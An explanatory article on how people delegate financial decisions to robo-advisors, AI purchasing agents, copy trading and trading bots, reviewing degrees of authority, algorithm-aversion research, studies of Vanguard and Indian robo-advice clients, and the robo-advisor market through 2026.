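# Delegating financial decisions to robo-advisors and purchasing agents

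## What it means to give a machine authority over money

Delegating a decision means letting someone or something else make it or carry it out on one's behalf. People have long delegated money matters to brokers, bankers and relatives, and since about 2008 they have also delegated them to software that invests, trades and shops. A robo-advisor picks an investment portfolio from a client's answers to a questionnaire, then usually manages it by algorithm. According to the US government's investor-education entry *Robo-adviser*, the questions usually cover goals, investment horizon, income, other assets and risk tolerance. A purchasing agent is an AI system that can choose goods and pay for them with a person's money.

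A hypothetical American couple keeps their retirement savings with a robo-advisor. They approved a plan when they signed up, and the software has since bought and sold funds without asking them. Their bank has a standing order to pay $400 into a college fund on the first of every month. They have also told Alexa for Shopping, the AI assistant in Amazon's store, to buy a pair of headphones when the price drops by 30%. Amazon says the assistant will then charge their default card. The same assistant adds pet food and paper towels to their cart each month, but one of them has to review the cart and check out.

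The standing order makes payments without asking but makes no decisions, while the robo-advisor makes many. Whether the shopping assistant pays depends on which feature the couple used.

### Four degrees of authority

Four degrees of authority cover most of the products on offer:

- With advice only, the software recommends and the person does the rest. The first robo-advisors worked this way: they proposed a portfolio and left the client to buy it. A price alert is advice too.
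- With action after approval, the software prepares a transaction and waits. The monthly cart of pet food is an example. So are robo-advisors for trading individual stocks, which usually ask the investor to approve every trade, according to D'Acunto and Rossi (2020), in *Robo-Advising*.
- With action within set limits, the person agrees once to a defined transaction or budget, and the software acts when the conditions hold. The headphone request belongs here, and so does the standing order, with a date in place of a price.
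- With full discretion, the person agrees to a goal or a plan and the software chooses the transactions. Robo-advisors for long-term saving work like this, and D'Acunto and Rossi think "robo-managers" would be a more accurate name for them.

The difference between authority within set limits and full discretion is one of degree. A robo-advisor with full discretion must still keep to the risk profile its client accepted, and a shopping agent limited to $200 for restocking a kitchen still has many choices to make. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the person could have written down the transaction in advance.

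Discretion in this sense belongs to the software. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission use the word similarly. Their guidance, as the National Law Review summarises it, concerns robo-advisers that provide "discretionary asset management services". D'Acunto and Rossi use "discretion" to mean nearly the opposite, the client's freedom to depart from the algorithm's recommendations, which is better called an override.

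*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a more general scale based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a simple program such as a standing order run alone. Agents may ask for approval at both low and high levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the agent carries out none of its own suggestions until the user agrees. At the fourth of the five levels, it plans and works alone, and turns to the user only when it is stuck or when an action is consequential. To judge how much autonomy a product that "asks for approval" has, one therefore needs to know which actions require approval.

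Feng and colleagues also worry about rubber-stamping, where a disengaged user approves whatever appears. The concern applies to investing because some trading robo-advisors generate all the trades for a new portfolio and let the investor accept them with one click. An investor who always clicks formally keeps the decision but has something close to a robo-manager.

### Who decides at each step

A single service can also hold different degrees of authority over different decisions. Rühr, Streich and colleagues (2019) assessed this for 30 services from the United States, Europe and Australia in *A Classification of Decision Automation and Delegation in Digital Investment Management Systems*. Two of the researchers went through the providers' websites with a representative investor profile and contacted staff for information the sites didn't provide.

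Their taxonomy separates automation from delegation, though people may mean both by "letting a machine do it". Automation describes whether the provider decides through human staff, an algorithm or a hybrid of the two. Delegation describes whether the client hands over none, part or all of the decision. Three levels of each would give nine combinations, but the provider's method is irrelevant if the client delegates nothing, so three of the nine collapse into one, leaving seven. The researchers then applied these seven to four steps in managing a portfolio.

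| Step | Provider's usual method | Services where the client hands over the whole decision |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing up the risk profile | Algorithm (83%) | 26% |
| Choosing which funds are eligible | Human staff (80%) | 100% |
| Setting the portfolio's weights | Algorithm (100%) | 67% |
| Rebalancing as prices move | Algorithm (70%) | 63% |

Rühr and colleagues sorted the services into five archetypes. The most common, the "guided delegate" (53% of the sample), lets the client adjust the risk profile and does everything after that. "Portfolio allocators" (10%) propose a portfolio and leave the client to carry it out, while "investment advisors" let the client adjust the proposal and ask the client to confirm before rebalancing. The last two archetypes give the client no role in any step, and differ mainly in whether people or an algorithm choose the eligible funds.

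The choice of eligible funds was the only decision in which no client in the sample had any say, and in four out of five services, staff rather than an algorithm made it. The products have surely changed since, but this result seems likely to last. A client who thinks they are handing money to an algorithm is also handing a good part of the decision to the firm's investment staff.

### Amount, reversibility, duration and revocation

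The degree of authority is a poor guide to how much someone could lose. The headphone request lets software spend without asking, but only on one product at a price the couple set. A robo-advisor that asks before every trade can still put someone's life savings into a bad portfolio if they carelessly approve one trade.

The amount at stake needs its own limit, and a limit on each purchase does not limit the total. With a limit of $50 per purchase and no monthly ceiling, an agent can still make twenty purchases and spend $1,000.

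How easily a decision can be reversed varies just as widely. Amazon says that customers can cancel an automatic purchase free of charge within 24 hours. The sale of a fund has no similar cancellation period. The household can buy the fund back, but only at the new price, and it may owe tax on the sale.

A permission can also outlast the need for it. An automatic purchase request at Amazon expires after six months unless the customer cancels it sooner, while a standing order or an investment mandate typically runs until somebody ends it. Even within six months, the couple could buy headphones elsewhere and forget the request.

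Revoking an agent's authority stops future actions but doesn't undo past ones. At the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user can watch the agent but not correct it, the only control left is an emergency off-switch. An override lets the client change one decision and keep the arrangement. In D'Acunto and Rossi's account, fully automated robo-advisors such as Wealthfront and Betterment gave clients little ability to override decisions. Services with preset guardrails let clients take somewhat more or less risk, but not accept one part of a plan and reject another.

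### What people gain and what they give up

The obvious benefit of delegating is time, since clients who keep full control of a portfolio have to monitor it themselves. An algorithm can watch prices continuously at little cost, which also makes the service affordable for less wealthy clients, whom human advisers tend to pass over because their hours are limited.

Delegation can also provide skill that an investor lacks. D'Acunto and Rossi cite research in which the median client of a large US brokerage held only three stocks between 1991 and 1996. In later samples from the United States and India, the figures were four and five. Standard finance theory considers this a serious mistake, because spreading money across many holdings lowers risk without necessarily lowering the expected return. Software that buys broad funds avoids this mistake by default.

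Delegation can also help with discipline, because people who know better still trade too much. They also show the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. A rule that rebalances on schedule does not have this tendency. In a 2019 survey by Rossi and Utkus, investors said they hired advisers largely for reasons other than returns, including peace of mind and the chance to hand over decisions, and most did not know what they paid for the service.

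The evidence of benefit is weaker for shopping. Amazon reports an average saving of 20% on automatic purchases. But these customers ask for a purchase only if the price falls, so every completed purchase counts as a saving. The figure also does not show how many of them would otherwise have bought nothing.

Alongside these gains, delegation brings risks of error, conflicts of interest and loss of control. Rühr and colleagues cite a study in which robo-advisors used less than two-thirds of the questions they asked to draw up a client's risk profile. Every later step relies on that profile, so an error in it spreads. ConsumerAffairs' *'Alexa+ for Shopping' can now track prices, compare products* warns that unattended shopping could lead to overspending, duplicate orders and buying things merely because they are on sale. These risks are plausible but have not been measured.

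Financial advice had conflicts of interest before robo-advisors existed. One study that D'Acunto and Rossi review found that accounts with a human adviser did worse than accounts without one, largely because they traded more, which earned the adviser commissions. Fisch, Turner and Labouré consider the potential for such conflicts in both robo-advisors and human advisers. With a robo-advisor, a conflict could arise in the human-picked fund list, since a firm can fill it with its affiliates' products. A shop that supplies the shopping agent has an even clearer interest in getting customers to buy. Amazon says that customers who use its assistant are over 60% more likely to buy something on that shopping trip. Part of that gap is probably because people close to a purchase have more questions and so are more likely to use the assistant, but a seller would still want to increase it.

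Loss of control is partly a feeling, which affects whether people delegate at all. Earlier research that Rühr and colleagues summarise links greater delegation to a weaker sense of control and more discomfort, though users will accept some of this to save effort.

### Algorithm aversion

Researchers often explain reluctance to delegate as algorithm aversion, which means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reported a narrower finding than the term now covers.

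In the first of five studies, 361 participants played a university admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done, using eight facts about each, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Over 15 practice rounds, some participants saw how the model's forecasts compared with the students' actual results, some saw how their own did, and some saw both, while a control group skipped the practice. Before making ten paid forecasts, everyone had to choose whether their own estimates or the model's would count for all ten. Each counted forecast earned $1 if it came within five percentiles of the student's true rank.

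The model did better in every study. People made 15–29% more error than the model when forecasting students, and 90–97% more when ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the 741 people across the five studies who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the larger human errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human. The effect persisted in one study where the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgment cannot be the whole explanation.

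This result is mainly about how people react to mistakes. Participants who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human. The result also concerns forecasting rather than managing money, since the stakes were a few dollars and nobody gave the model authority to do anything. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same three researchers, concludes that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly. That finding is more directly relevant to the design of an override.

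Later work has broadened the term and weakened the claim. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, collects several competing definitions, including giving less weight to a computer's advice than to identical advice from a person. Antoniou also separates two possible causes: people may believe that algorithms are less able than humans, or they may dislike using algorithms even when they believe the two are equally able. Good performance data should correct the belief but not remove the dislike. Dietvorst and colleagues found a hint of this dislike, since most participants who were equally confident in both forecasters bet on the human. They caution that their confidence scale may not have captured everything participants felt about a model they had seen err.

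Antoniou's own preregistered experiment found no aversion of either kind. Participants judged whether answers to five economics questions were correct, and did not favour answers attributed to human economists over those attributed to AI chatbots. Judging an answer is very different from entrusting someone with savings, but an investment experiment by Germann and Merkle, which Antoniou cites, found no strong preference either. It no longer seems safe to assume that people generally dislike algorithms.

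### Stated willingness and actual use

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) notes that the research literature describes distrust of algorithms, yet the public relies on them for web searches, flights, films and, through Betterment, investments. Part of the explanation is that surveys measure stated willingness, or what people say they would let a machine do, while account records, purchases and logs show actual use, or what they have let it do.

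People answering a survey have no money at stake, and their answers tend to leave out the details that would settle a real decision. Someone who refuses to "let AI spend my money" may be picturing an open-ended permission, and might happily accept one purchase at a named price with a day to cancel. Others may approve of an agent because it has not yet ordered the wrong thing. Surveys about spending limits are useful for showing what people worry about, but they don't reliably predict which features those people will switch on.

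Paid experiments attach a consequence to the choice and can isolate a cause, which surveys and account records seldom do. But they are artificial. Dietvorst and colleagues made people commit to the model or the human for all ten forecasts, while a real investor could give a robo-advisor a tenth of the money and watch it for a year. In their first study, the model's forecasts would have earned the average participant $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participant's own. That forty-cent difference may be too small to overcome a dislike of the model that people would set aside if their pension were at stake.

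Account data show what people do with real money over long periods, but they cover only people who signed up and choices the product allowed. A client who never overrides the algorithm may trust it, have forgotten the account, or be unable to override it. Signing up also doesn't show that someone prefers an algorithm to a person, because a saver with too little money to interest a human adviser was probably choosing between the algorithm and no adviser.

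Company usage figures need the same care, because one product can involve several degrees of authority. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) distinguishes Auto-Buy, which completes a purchase at a target price, from Scheduled Actions, which can fill a cart for the customer to review. A shopper turns on Auto-Buy by confirming the price and ticking a box, according to a reporter's test in Modern Retail's *Amazon's shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*. Amazon says its assistant helped more than 300 million customers in 2025, but that total includes people who only asked questions about products, and Amazon does not say how many turned on Auto-Buy.

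## Robo-advisors since 2008 and the people who signed up

Wealthfront, one of the oldest robo-advisors, dates from 2007, according to Renaissance Capital (2025). Its early rivals appeared within a few years. Robo-advisors have not replaced human financial advisers, although some forecasters expected them to. Researchers have used nearly two decades of their account records to study who joined, what the software changed, and whether clients were better off.

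### From questionnaire to portfolio

A new client starts with a questionnaire. Morningstar's *2025 Robo-Advisor Report* (2025), which assesses 16 US services, found that the questions typically cover investing experience, feelings about risk and loss, and how likely the client is to sell when prices fall. Some services ask a handful of questions and others more than a dozen, and the industry has no agreed list of what to ask.

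The questions can measure risk tolerance, which is a person's willingness to take risk, and risk capacity, which is their ability to take it given their finances and when they need the money. Someone who is comfortable with risk but plans to buy a house next year has high tolerance and low capacity. Wealthfront asks about both, Betterment asks mainly about capacity, and E-Trade's short questionnaire leaves capacity out. The same person could therefore get quite different portfolios from different firms.

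The software turns the answers into a risk score and uses it to pick a portfolio from a menu. E-Trade's menu has six portfolios, Fidelity Go has eight risk levels and Wealthfront has 20. The portfolios usually consist of exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares, and most of these funds track a market index. Fidelity Go uses six stock and bond funds, while Schwab uses more than 50. Morningstar thinks simple, cheap portfolios suit small accounts, but it does not consider either approach better in general.

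Clients can usually adjust the recommended portfolio a little. E-Trade and Wells Fargo let them move one step up or down the risk scale. Wealthfront lets them choose funds from a list and, in some situations, forbid trading in particular stocks.

### How much to hold in stocks

The most important choice is how much of the portfolio to hold in stocks. Finance theory has a standard rule for this:

Share in stocks = expected excess return ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

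The excess return is what stocks are expected to earn above a safe investment such as Treasury bills. Variance is the square of volatility, which measures how widely returns swing from year to year. Risk aversion measures how much a person dislikes those swings.

The rule comes from weighing return against risk. If *w* is the share in stocks, *μ* their expected excess return, *σ* their volatility and *γ* the investor's risk aversion, then the portfolio's expected excess return is *wμ* and its variance is *w²σ²*. Suppose the investor wants to maximize *wμ* − (*γ*/2)*w²σ²*. As *w* rises, the return term grows at the rate *μ* and the risk penalty grows at the rate *γwσ²*. The best share is where the two rates are equal, which gives *w* = *μ*/(*γσ²*).

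With an excess return of 5%, volatility of 16% and risk aversion of 4, the share in stocks is 0.05 ÷ (4 × 0.0256), or about 49%. A client with a risk aversion of 2 should hold 98%, and a more cautious one with a risk aversion of 8 should hold 24%.

The share to hold in stocks depends just as heavily on the forecast return, which the client never sees. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024), a study of Vanguard clients, uses an index of world stocks with an average excess return of 5.3% a year and an index of US stocks with 7.9%. Nobody knows which figure will be closer to actual returns over the next twenty years, but with volatility and risk aversion as above, the first implies holding 52% in stocks and the second 77%.

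Robo-advisors differ in how closely they follow this theory, and a menu of six portfolios can only approximate it. People cannot report *γ* directly, so the questionnaire is a rough substitute for measuring it. The simple rule also ignores wages, housing and when the client needs the money, which is one reason to ask about risk capacity separately.

### Rebalancing and fees

Once the client accepts the plan, the software buys the funds and keeps their proportions near the targets. Vanguard Digital Advisor, for example, trades when the mix drifts by more than five percentage points. Suppose a client has $100,000 and a target of 49% in stocks. If stocks rise by 25% and nothing else moves, the account holds $61,250 in stocks out of $112,250, or nearly 55%. The drift is now more than five points, so the software sells about $6,250 of stocks and buys bonds. After a crash it would sell bonds and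 buy stocks, at a time when many people would rather sell their stocks.

Rebalancing keeps a portfolio at its chosen risk level but does not check that the level still suits the client. At most services, the client has to check this by retaking the questionnaire. Betterment and Fidelity Go send a reminder at least once a year. A few services, including Betterment and Vanguard, also offer a "glide path" that shifts money from stocks to bonds as the client's goal gets closer.

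The median advisory fee in Morningstar's sample was 0.25% of assets a year, compared with about 1% for a traditional adviser. On $100,000 that is $250 instead of $1,000, plus the costs of the underlying funds. Flat fees can take a much larger percentage of small accounts. Acorns, an app that invests the spare change from everyday purchases, charges at least $3 a month, which Morningstar calculates is 2.53% a year on the average Acorns account of about $1,425.

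Some of the cost does not appear as a fee. Ally Invest charges 0.30% for a portfolio with 2% in cash and nothing for its default portfolio, which holds 30% in cash. On a $10,000 account, the free version saves $30 a year and keeps an extra $2,800 in cash. If half of that would otherwise have been in stocks, the client gives up about $70 a year in expected return, at the 5% used above. A cautious client might want that much cash anyway, but few people would notice the trade-off when they sign up for a service with no fee.

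### A portfolio tool in India

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) was the first study of how robo-advice changed individual investors' portfolios. It examined a large Indian brokerage with more than 800,000 retail accounts, which introduced a "portfolio optimizer" in July 2015. The tool read a client's holdings and calculated new weights that offered a better balance of risk and return. The client could then make all the trades with one click. In the terms of the previous section, this was action after approval, and the tool dealt in individual stocks instead of funds.

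Clients who adopted the tool had similar demographics to those who did not, and had dealt with human advisers about as much, but they already traded more and had more money in their accounts.

The benefit depended on how diversified a client already was. In a presentation of the study, D'Acunto and colleagues report that less diversified clients increased the number of stocks they held by more than 80% and cut their portfolios' volatility by more than half. Their trades also did better on average. Clients who were already well diversified ended up with slightly fewer stocks, barely lower volatility and similar returns. They also traded more and paid the brokerage much higher fees. The researchers concluded that these clients used the optimizer too often.

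The second group shows the risk of tools that make trading easy. The optimizer always finds slightly better portfolio weights, so each click may look like an improvement, but the gains can be smaller than the cost of the trades. The brokerage earned more when clients clicked more, so it had little reason to discourage them.

Clients in both groups did show less of the disposition effect after they adopted the tool. They also became less prone to chasing recent price rises and to selling whichever stocks had the most extreme returns.

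To test whether the tool caused this last change, D'Acunto and colleagues compared clients who answered a call from their broker with clients who missed one. Whether someone answers on a given day is partly luck, so the two groups should be more alike than adopters and non-adopters in general. People who answer their broker's calls may still differ from those who don't, but this comparison is much better than assuming that adopters and non-adopters are alike.

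### Vanguard's hybrid service

Rossi and Utkus conducted the largest study of a service that trades on its own. They examined Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, a hybrid robo-advisor whose clients can also talk to a human adviser. In early 2019 it managed $115 billion, which by the count they cite was more than all other US robo-advisors combined. A human adviser explained the plan to each client, and once the client accepted it, the software traded automatically and reviewed the account every quarter. Clients could ask for changes, though anecdotally they rarely did.

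The main sample is 55,202 people who had managed their own Vanguard investments, signed up between 2015 and 2017, and stayed for at least six months. Their average age was 64. The median client had $407,652 at Vanguard and had been investing there for more than 15 years.

| Average client | Before joining | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fund holdings in index funds | 46% | 81% |
| Share of fund holdings in international funds | 11% | 31% |
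| Share of wealth in stocks | 56% | 59% |
| Share of wealth in bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Share of wealth in cash | 19% | 2% |
| Yearly cost of the funds | 0.23% | 0.10% |

The average share of wealth held in stocks barely changed, but individual clients' shares changed a lot in both directions. Before joining, the middle 80% of clients held from 15% to 92% of their wealth in stocks. Six months after joining, the range was 39% to 85%, because the software moved people with unusual portfolios towards a common standard.

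Rossi and Utkus measured the benefit with the Sharpe ratio, which divides a portfolio's expected excess return by its volatility. The average ratio rose 16%, from 0.329 to 0.382. Expected returns fell slightly, from 3.22% to 3.03% a year, but volatility fell more, from 9.29% to 7.82%. The worst portfolios improved most. The ratio rose from 0.078 to 0.314 at the fifth percentile, but only from 0.404 to 0.424 at the 95th.

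These figures describe how the portfolios were designed more than what clients earned. The expected returns come from a model of how each holding moves with the world market, and they seem to exclude both fund costs and the advisory fee. The average client's total cost rose from 0.23% to about 0.40% a year after joining. Rossi and Utkus list lower fees among the effects of joining, and fund costs fell by more than half, but the service charged up to 0.30% a year. On $400,000, the total rose from $920 to $1,600 a year.

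A rough calculation from the study's averages gives the advised portfolios about 12% more return per unit of volatility before costs, but less than 5% more after fund costs and the full advisory fee. The fee also covered a financial plan and someone to talk to, which may be worth more to clients than the portfolio. The investment gain alone looks modest for a typical client, and large only for those who started with poor portfolios.

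### Who gained most

Rossi and Utkus used a machine-learning method to find which of 14 client characteristics best predicted the improvement. The share of wealth in stocks before joining accounted for 78% of the model's predictive power, and the share in cash for another 8.5%. Age accounted for 0.4%, and sex for almost none. People who had owned no stocks gained the most. The gains shrank quickly as the starting share in stocks rose to 10%, and changed little above 40%.

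Some of this improvement comes from the choice of measure. An all-cash portfolio has a Sharpe ratio close to zero, so almost any sensible mix of stocks and bonds will look much better. Whether the person is better off depends on why they held cash. Someone who had put off investing for ten years probably gained a lot, while someone who was about to buy a house may not have.

The result also depends on the method. An earlier draft, *Who Benefits from Robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020), used a different sample and measured performance by clients' actual returns. In that draft, performance improved more for clients who began with more in stocks, the opposite of the published result. The published version is the better guide, since returns over a few months or years contain a lot of luck. But the finding that clients with little in stocks gain most is less certain than the broader finding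 that the service replaced scattered portfolios with diversified ones.

Clients also saved time. In the month they joined, they spent about 90 extra minutes on the website, perhaps to see what the software was doing. Later they spent about 30 fewer minutes a month than before joining, a saving of six hours a year. Rossi and Utkus value this at roughly $450 a year, assuming that clients still work and earn about $72 an hour. But the clients' median age was 65, so many were probably retired, which makes the dollar estimate doubtful even if the time estimate is right.

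In India, by contrast, D'Acunto and colleagues found that clients of every kind logged in more after adopting the optimizer. This makes sense because the Indian tool did nothing until the client came back and clicked, while Vanguard's software kept working without client input.

A French service studied in *Augmenting Investment Decisions with Robo-Advice* (Bianchi and Brière, 2020) falls between the two. It recommended portfolios to people in workplace savings plans and suggested when to rebalance, but left each decision to the saver. Those who used it took more risk, earned better returns for the risk they took, and kept closer to their target mix than savers who managed alone. People can apparently benefit without handing over full discretion, at least if they are willing to act on suggestions, but many are not. Rossi and Utkus conclude that automatic execution is crucial if advice is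 to work, citing a German study by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which very few households followed free and unbiased advice.

### Are the clients young beginners?

People often picture robo-advisor clients as young, with little money and no investing experience. Firms encourage this picture, and it is fairly accurate for some services. Wealthfront markets itself to Millennials and Generation Z, and its clients are about 38 on average, according to Bizologie's *Wealthfront’s S-1*, a summary of the company's share prospectus. Renaissance Capital puts the average client's assets there at about $67,000, including cash accounts. Acorns clients have far less.

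The clients in the two large academic studies don't fit this picture. The Indian adopters were more active and had more money than other clients of the same brokerage. The Vanguard clients were close to retirement and fairly rich, and the median client had 286 times as much money as the average Acorns account.

Part of the difference comes from how each service selects its clients. Vanguard's hybrid service now requires at least $50,000, which excludes most people in their twenties. Rossi and Utkus also studied only people who had previously managed their own investments, so their sample has no beginners and cannot show how common beginners are among robo-advisor clients as a whole.

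The answer also depends on whether one counts people or dollars. A typical account at a start-up may well belong to a younger person with a small balance, but Vanguard's service held most of the money in 2019, so a typical dollar managed by a robo-advisor probably belonged to someone much older. Dollars matter at least as much as accounts in judging how much authority people give software over their savings. Older clients also have [particular needs](#), such as drawing down savings in retirement, that most robo-advisors do not yet help with.

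Surveys suggest that robo-advisor clients may overrate their financial knowledge. Piehlmaier (2022), in *Overconfidence and the adoption of robo-advice*, found that overconfident US investors were more likely to use robo-advice and financially literate ones less likely. These findings may overlap, because researchers commonly measure overconfidence by comparing how much people think they know with how they score on a test. A low score therefore makes a person look both less literate and more overconfident. Survey respondents may also be unsure whether the service they use counts as a robo-advisor.

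The Vanguard records show the decision to join more directly, because they include 319,147 people who considered the service, of whom 31% adopted it. People were more likely to sign up if they paid high fund fees, had volatile portfolios or had recently done badly, and when the market was turbulent. Richer people were less likely to sign up. People were seven or eight percentage points more likely to join, from a base of 21%, if a human adviser arranged an appointment in the month they began enrolling. Appointments that investors arranged themselves made no clear difference.

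Rossi and Utkus conclude that the people who stood to gain most were the most likely to join. This tendency is weak, since all the characteristics in their model together explain only about 4% of the variation in who signed up. Account records don't show most of the reasons why people delegate or decline. The appointments may matter because a conversation reassures people about handing over control, or because advisers call people who already seem interested.

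### Separating the service from the people who chose it

People choose when to join a robo-advisor, so comparing clients before and after can confuse the effect of the software with the effect of whatever led them to join. A new client may have just retired, inherited money or decided to take their finances seriously. Some would have moved into index funds without the software. The Vanguard clients were already changing their portfolios in the months before they joined, partly by moving money into cash. Rossi and Utkus therefore compared holdings six months before joining with holdings six months after, and they call their results descriptive rather than causal.

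They also make a good argument that selection cannot explain everything. Once a client accepts the plan, an algorithm they have not seen makes the trades. Tens of thousands of people with very different portfolios are unlikely to have all been about to choose the same few funds in the same month, so the software clearly caused the new portfolios. But the data cannot show what clients would have held a year later without it, or therefore how much of the improvement is due to the service. A smaller problem is that the six-month requirement leaves out people who joined and quickly left.

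Changes in a provider's rules offer a cleaner test. In *Robo advisers and access to wealth management*, Reher and Sokolinski (2024) studied what happened when a large US robo-advisor cut its account minimum from $5,000 to $500. Savers did not choose the timing, so a jump in sign-ups among people with less money must be largely due to the new rule. Participation rose among middle-class households but not among the poorest. The researchers estimate moderate benefits for the new clients, larger for the middle-aged than for millennials. An earlier study by Reher and Sun, which Rossi and Utkus summarise, also found that a lower minimum brought in more money.

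This result shows that some people with small savings wanted a robo-advisor but could not get one. A lower minimum was not enough for the poorest households, most likely because they had little or nothing to invest. Low use in these two groups is therefore not evidence that they disliked algorithms.

### The market in 2026

Robo-advisors remain a small part of the investment business. Morningstar puts their US assets in 2024 at between $634 billion and $754 billion, about 2% of the $36.8 trillion retail market. Two years earlier its estimate was $740 billion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *18 top robo advisors ranked from worst to best morningstar* (2023). The estimates are too rough to show whether the total rose or fell, but the rapid growth people once expected had not happened by 2024.

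Betterment and Wealthfront, the two best-known independent firms, have since grown. The comparison site Investing in the Web reports that Betterment manages more than $70 billion and that Wealthfront passed $100 billion in August 2026. The Wealthfront figure overstates how much people have delegated, because it includes cash accounts, in which the software makes no investment decisions. At the end of June, Wealthfront had 1.49 million clients and held $99.1 billion, of which $54.3 billion was in investment accounts (Wealthfront, 2026).

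Assets in those investment accounts grew by a third, or $13.6 billion, in a year. In June, clients deposited about $400 million more than they withdrew. At that rate all year, net deposits would explain only about $4.8 billion of the increase. Rising markets probably produced most of the rest. Asset growth is therefore a poor measure of how many more people are willing to delegate, and the 15% rise in client numbers is a better one.

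Several large financial firms have given up on robo-advice:

- Northwestern Mutual bought LearnVest in 2015 and closed it three years later.
- Morgan Stanley phased out its own service after it bought E-Trade in 2020.
- BlackRock sold FutureAdvisor's consumer business to Ritholtz Wealth Management in 2023.
- J.P. Morgan closed its service in December 2023 because of weak demand.
- Goldman Sachs sold Marcus Invest to Betterment in April 2024.

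The research firm Condor Capital argues in ThinkAdvisor's *10 best robo advisors q2 2024* (2024) that the departures of Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan show how hard it is to make a good profit at very low prices. At an annual fee of 0.25%, a client with $10,000 brings in $25 a year. That has to cover advertising, customer service and regulation, and a single long phone call could use it up.

The remaining firms have dealt with the problem in different ways. Betterment charges $4 a month on balances below $20,000, unless the client sets up regular deposits, and has raised the price of its premium plan to 0.65%. Fidelity charges no advisory fee up to $25,000, which a large firm can afford if some of those clients later buy other services. Wealthfront earns money from cash accounts as well as investing. It is still under pressure, since its quarterly revenue rose by only 1% while its assets rose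 by 12%, according to Insider Monkey's *Wealthfront (WLTH) Tops $100 Billion in Platform Assets*.

Established firms now lead the market, and most services have added human advisers. By the start of 2025, Morningstar could find only one major service without them. Clients may want a person to talk to, but firms also benefit, because a human adviser can justify a higher fee and help with taxes, insurance and estates.

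In October 2026, the investing app M1 launched an AI adviser for households that wealth managers turn away (Cohen, 2026, *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away*). The service has no human advisers, charges no advisory fee through 2027, and already advises on more than $1 billion. Because clients don't yet pay an advisory fee, early growth will not show whether they would be willing to pay one.

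## Copy trading and automated trading bots

Robo-advisors usually buy broad funds and hold them for years. People who want to trade more actively without making each trade themselves can use copy trading or a trading bot. In copy trading, a person's account automatically repeats the trades of another investor, called the leader. A trading bot is a program that buys and sells according to a rule its user has written or bought.

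In copy trading, the user gives full discretion to the trader being copied, who is usually a stranger, and the software only carries out the trades. A bot that follows a rule its user understands has authority only within set limits.

### How copying works

Platforms such as eToro and ZuluTrade rank traders by measures such as last year's return or the percentage of profitable trades, and some add a risk score. A follower picks a leader to copy and sets aside some money. The platform then repeats each of the leader's trades in proportion (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, *Copy Trading*, 2018). If the leader puts 1% of their portfolio into a trade, the platform puts 1% of the follower's set-aside money into the same trade. The follower can stop copying at any time, and the platform then closes the copied positions at the market price. Some platforms also offer a stop-loss, which closes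 the positions if losses reach a chosen level.

Most platforms pay leaders for having followers. In 2018 ZuluTrade paid leaders a commission on their followers' trading volume, roughly 50 cents on a $10,000 currency trade, which rewards frequent trading. eToro paid some leaders up to 2% a year of the money followers invested in copying them, giving those leaders an incentive to attract followers. Followers also pay ordinary trading costs, such as the gap between buying and selling prices.

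Suppose a follower allocates $2,000 to copying a leader's trades and sets a stop-loss at $1,400. The leader commits 40% of their account to a currency trade with tenfold leverage, which creates a position ten times the size of the stake. The follower's account copies the trade in the same proportion, so an $800 stake controls $8,000 of currency. The price falls by 5%, which costs the follower $400 and leaves $1,600. Over the weekend, while the market is closed, the price drops by another 4% of its starting level. The stop-loss takes effect at the first price available on Monday, leaving $1,280. The follower has lost $720, or 36%, instead of the $600 they had planned to risk.

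If the price recovers on Tuesday, a leader who held on gets the money back, but the follower doesn't. Even if it never recovers, the leader's fees may cover their own $18,000 loss, since a 2% fee on $1 million of followers' money earns $20,000 a year. Few leaders attract that much money. Only about 1% of eToro's ranked traders had any followers in May 2018, and the top 5% of those accounted for 93% of all copying relationships.

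### How rankings encourage risk

Apesteguia and colleagues tested how rankings and copying affected 176 students in Heidelberg. The students first chose among four lotteries, which revealed how much risk they liked. They then chose one of four artificial assets, each starting at a price of 100, and could sell it at any point over 40 periods. In a crash, the price dropped to 50 and stayed there.

| Asset | Change each period | Chance of a crash each period | Average final price if never sold |
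|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | 100 |
| B | +5% or −4% | None | 122 |
| C | +5.5% or −3% | 1% | 127 |
| D | +10% or −3% | 4% | 118 |

The averages in the last column follow from the other two columns. Asset D has only a 20% chance of getting through all 40 periods without a crash (0.96⁴⁰). It ends at nearly 400 on average if it doesn't crash, and at 50 if it does. D pays less on average than B or C when held to the end, so it makes sense only for someone who enjoys risk. Judging by the lotteries, 3 of the 176 students did.

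Everyone then played a second round. A control group of 80 chose again without any new information. Another 48 students first saw a ranking of the control group's first-round earnings, along with the assets each person had picked. The last 48 saw the same ranking and could also copy someone on it, which meant they received whatever that person earned in the second round.

In the control group, 32% chose asset D, compared with 48% of those who saw the ranking and 65% of those who could also copy. The last figure counts copiers as choosing the asset their leader had held before. Of the 17 students who copied, 12 picked the top earner, and 15 picked someone who had held D. Students who had been more cautious in the lotteries were more likely to copy. The gap between 48% and 65% is only eight people, so the evidence is stronger for the combined effect of the ranking and the copy button than for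 the effect of the button alone.

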